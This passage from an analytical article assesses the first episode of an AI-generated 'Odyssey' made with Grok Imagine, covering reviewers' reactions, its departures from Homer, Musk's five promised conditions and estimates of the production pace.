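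Penelope's speech about duty is harder to reconcile with Homer. In Book 18 she recalls that on the day Odysseus left, he held her by the wrist, warned her that not all the Greeks would return, asked her to look after his parents, and told her to remarry once their son had grown a beard. She does not recall encouraging him. Elsewhere she cannot bear to name Troy properly and calls it something like "Evil-Ilion". She says these things after twenty years of waiting, and she may have felt differently when he left. Still, a viewer who knows the poem will find it odd to hear her argue for the war.

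The scenes of Telemachus fit Homer's chronology, since he was a baby when his father sailed and would have grown up during the war, but they fit his character less well. In Book 2, the grown Telemachus tells the men of Ithaca that he is too weak to defend his house and has never learned to fight. His father's absence explains this, but a film that shows him training as a boy needs another explanation.

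The seasick soldier has no obvious source in the poem, but he is an ordinary detail, like the Cyclops's cheese baskets, and is closer to Homer's style than the speeches are.

### What reviewers thought

Reviewers generally thought the sea and the land looked better than the people. GeekTyrant called some of the landscapes impressive and the ships convincing, and thought a few moments could have come from a Hollywood production. The TechCrunch reviewer found the episode less ugly than expected and more impressive than other videos Musk had posted, and in places might have believed that real actors were sailing across a real sea. Vargas (2026), in *Grok’s AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, also gave Grok Imagine credit for its ancient landscapes.

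Faces were the most common complaint about the picture. Vargas found them interchangeable, a serious fault in a story that depends on people recognising one another. Amprazis noticed blank stares. 环球网's *马斯克分享AI版《奥德赛》首集，AI视频常见问题集中显现* (2026), a Chinese summary of a review in Mashable, lists teeth that are too perfect, hair that moves almost like water, and oddly blurred skin. Background textures also seem to pop into place, as they do in a video game that is slow to load them.

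These faults have different causes. The perfect teeth probably come from the model's training images, which include many more advertisements than realistic pictures of Bronze Age teeth. A director can ask for worse teeth or fix them in the reference image. The faces may look interchangeable because the makers described several men as bearded Greek warriors without giving each a distinctive reference image, which would tend to make the generator produce similar men. The update of 31 July gave the makers a way to avoid this. Moving hair and skin are harder to correct because the generator has to produce them again in every frame.

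Reviewers liked the performances less than the images. GamesRadar+ complained of stilted delivery and "uncanny AI actors", and Vargas called the acting robotic. The script made the acting harder to judge. TechCrunch's reviewer thought the lines made Nolan's "Our age of bronze is collapsing!" sound like Shakespeare. A good actor can improve a weak line by hesitating or seeming not to mean it. A generator has only the line and the prompt's directions for speaking it, so if the prompt asks for a man shouting "vengeance!", the generator will usually add nothing to that.

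According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one viewer on X wrote that the hard cuts made it obvious where one prompt ended and another began. A hard cut is a change from one shot to the next without a fade or other effect, and nearly every film has hundreds. Viewers normally overlook them because the light, voices and actors' movements continue across the cut, but they notice the cut when separate clips do not match. Colour grading and continuous background sound can hide some of the mismatch, so the complaint is partly about editing.

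Several reviewers were bored. The TechCrunch reviewer, who had no trouble sitting through Nolan's nearly three-hour film, was checking how much time was left before the episode was half over. The reviewer called it "completely airless" and said a player would skip it in a game. GamesRadar+ warned that the battle might put viewers to sleep. GeekTyrant gave a more useful explanation, that the characters make dramatic declarations before the audience has any reason to care about them. A better video model would not solve this, because the makers chose to begin with a long narration and to fit a family quarrel, a voyage and a war into seven minutes.

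Many people made fun of the English dialogue. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted one user who wrote: "It supposed to be historically correct. Why are they talking in English?" The objection is weak on its own, since Nolan's characters also speak English and audiences accept the convention. It is stronger against Musk, who had welcomed the idea of an *Odyssey* in Homeric Greek just before he made the promise. Even Homeric Greek would not have been accurate for the Bronze Age, because it is a poetic mixture of dialects that nobody spoke in everyday life.

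Comments on X included "soulless" and "terrible", according to GamesRadar+, and Amprazis quoted one that called the episode rubbish. Other users thought it was a good step forward, and one saw "a lot of room for growth", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The harshest article, TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan*, called the episode "a spectacular failure" on 2 November and traced the project to "petty bigotries".

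Some of this hostility is surely aimed at Musk. Every reviewer knew who had commissioned the episode and why, and nobody seems to have shown it to viewers without telling them who made it, as the firms that rank video generators do with single clips. But politics alone is unlikely to explain the complaints. GeekTyrant called the technology "pretty remarkable" and saw exciting possibilities for independent film-makers, yet it criticised the story and the performances in much the same way as reviewers who disliked the whole idea.

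### Episode 1 and the checklist

The makers have not said which century they are showing, so it is difficult to judge the accuracy of the objects on screen. Reviewers found the ships convincing, but a convincing ship can still be inaccurate. Nolan's Viking longship looks entirely convincing because it is a real ship, but its design is from a much later period than the story. No archaeologist or classicist seems to have published an assessment of the armour, houses and clothes in Episode 1. Amprazis wrote of major historical errors, but the main examples were the English speech and the choice of events. No reviewer reported anything as plainly modern as the earplugs in the Calypso clip, which may mean the makers checked the episode more carefully.

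None of the published descriptions of the first episode mention Homer's gods. In the poem, Zeus and Athena discuss Odysseus within the first hundred lines, before any human character appears. The hero's cunning also seems to be missing, since he deals with the war by arguing and hitting the furniture. The Cyclops, the Sirens and Penelope's test come later in the story, so a first episode need not include them.

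Another item on the checklist is whether the makers applied one rule to everyone's appearance. TechCrunch's reviewer wrote that all the characters had "a Musk-approved skin color", meaning white. If the rule is to follow Homer's wording, Odysseus needs at least a strong tan, and reviewers do not say whether he has one. An all-white cast is closer to the preference Musk expressed in his posts about Nolan's film than to Homer's text.

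### Episode 1 and the five conditions

Musk's July promise contained five conditions. The table compares what the public could watch in early December with the strictest and most generous readings of each condition.

| Condition | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine makes it | Not met: a studio and a director made the episode with the software | Probably met, if the voices also came from Grok Imagine |
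| Full-length | Not met: 7 minutes of the usual 80 or 90 | Not met: 7 minutes, against a threshold of more than 40 |
| Historically accurate | Not met: English speech and no stated period | Possibly met: no reviewer named an object from a later age |
| True to the art of Homer | Not met: no gods, and events from before the poem | Partly met: recognisable characters, but the main story has not begun |
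| By the end of 2026 | Not met so far | Not met so far, but the makers could finish privately by 31 December |

The makers could defend their prologue as consistent with the condition about Homer's art. Nolan also went beyond the *Odyssey*, and a scholar interviewed in the University of Illinois' *How does the film ‘The Odyssey’ compare with Homer’s epic poem?* (2026) described how ancient bards performed the poem aloud with grand gestures and changes of voice. That tradition makes a narrator easier to justify in an *Odyssey* than in most films.

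The episode's starting point is harder to defend. The Roman poet Horace praised Homer for taking his audience straight into the middle of events, and for not beginning the Trojan War with the egg from which Helen hatched. Odysseus does not appear in the first four books of the Odyssey, and the audience learns what he is like from the people who miss him. Episode 1 introduces him at once and explains the war in advance. Plenty of good films tell their stories in order, but Musk had promised to be true to Homer's art, and this arrangement gives up one of its most admired features.

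### The pace

The Free Press Journal reported the promise on 22 July, and the episode came out 93 days later. Another 69 days remained until 31 December. The company had therefore published:

7 × 60 ÷ 93 ≈ 4.5 seconds of film a day

At that rate, the remaining 69 days would add a little over five minutes, bringing the total to about 12 minutes. A 90-minute film would be ready in late October 2029, 1,196 days after the promise.

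But a release date is weak evidence of how fast people are working. Nobody outside the project knows when production began. The makers may have spent much of the 93 days agreeing terms, writing a script and waiting for the 31 July update. Later episodes can also reuse work from the first, such as the reference images of Odysseus and Penelope and the look of the ships. Several teams can make different episodes at the same time, and a company may hold finished ones to release at regular intervals.

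Other productions have been much faster. Atomico's *Wonder Studios* claims that the studio lets people make cinematic work "in days instead of months". Atomico is an investor and has a reason to praise the studio, but *Hell Grind* took only two weeks to make, far less time than Musk's company had left in October.

The estimate could also be too optimistic. Later episodes would need the Cyclops, a storm and long conversations in the same hall, which are harder to keep consistent than a montage of departure and war. The reception may have made the company less eager to continue, or persuaded the makers to start again with a better script.

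No second episode seems to have appeared by 5 December. To pass 40 minutes by the end of the year, the makers needed five more episodes of the same length as the first, or one about every 14 days. At that rate, three of them would have been out by 5 December. To reach 90 minutes, they needed twelve more, or one about every six days, and seven would have been out by that date.

On 5 December, the company had 26 days left. To get from seven minutes to 90, it would have to publish more than three minutes a day, about 42 times the rate up to October. It could hardly do that with any care if it started from nothing. It could still release a long film all at once if Wonder and Dev Walker, or another team, have been working on one since the summer. Koosha's film was nearly finished before the public heard of it, so this is possible, but neither Wonder nor SpaceXAI is known to have said that such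 a film exists.
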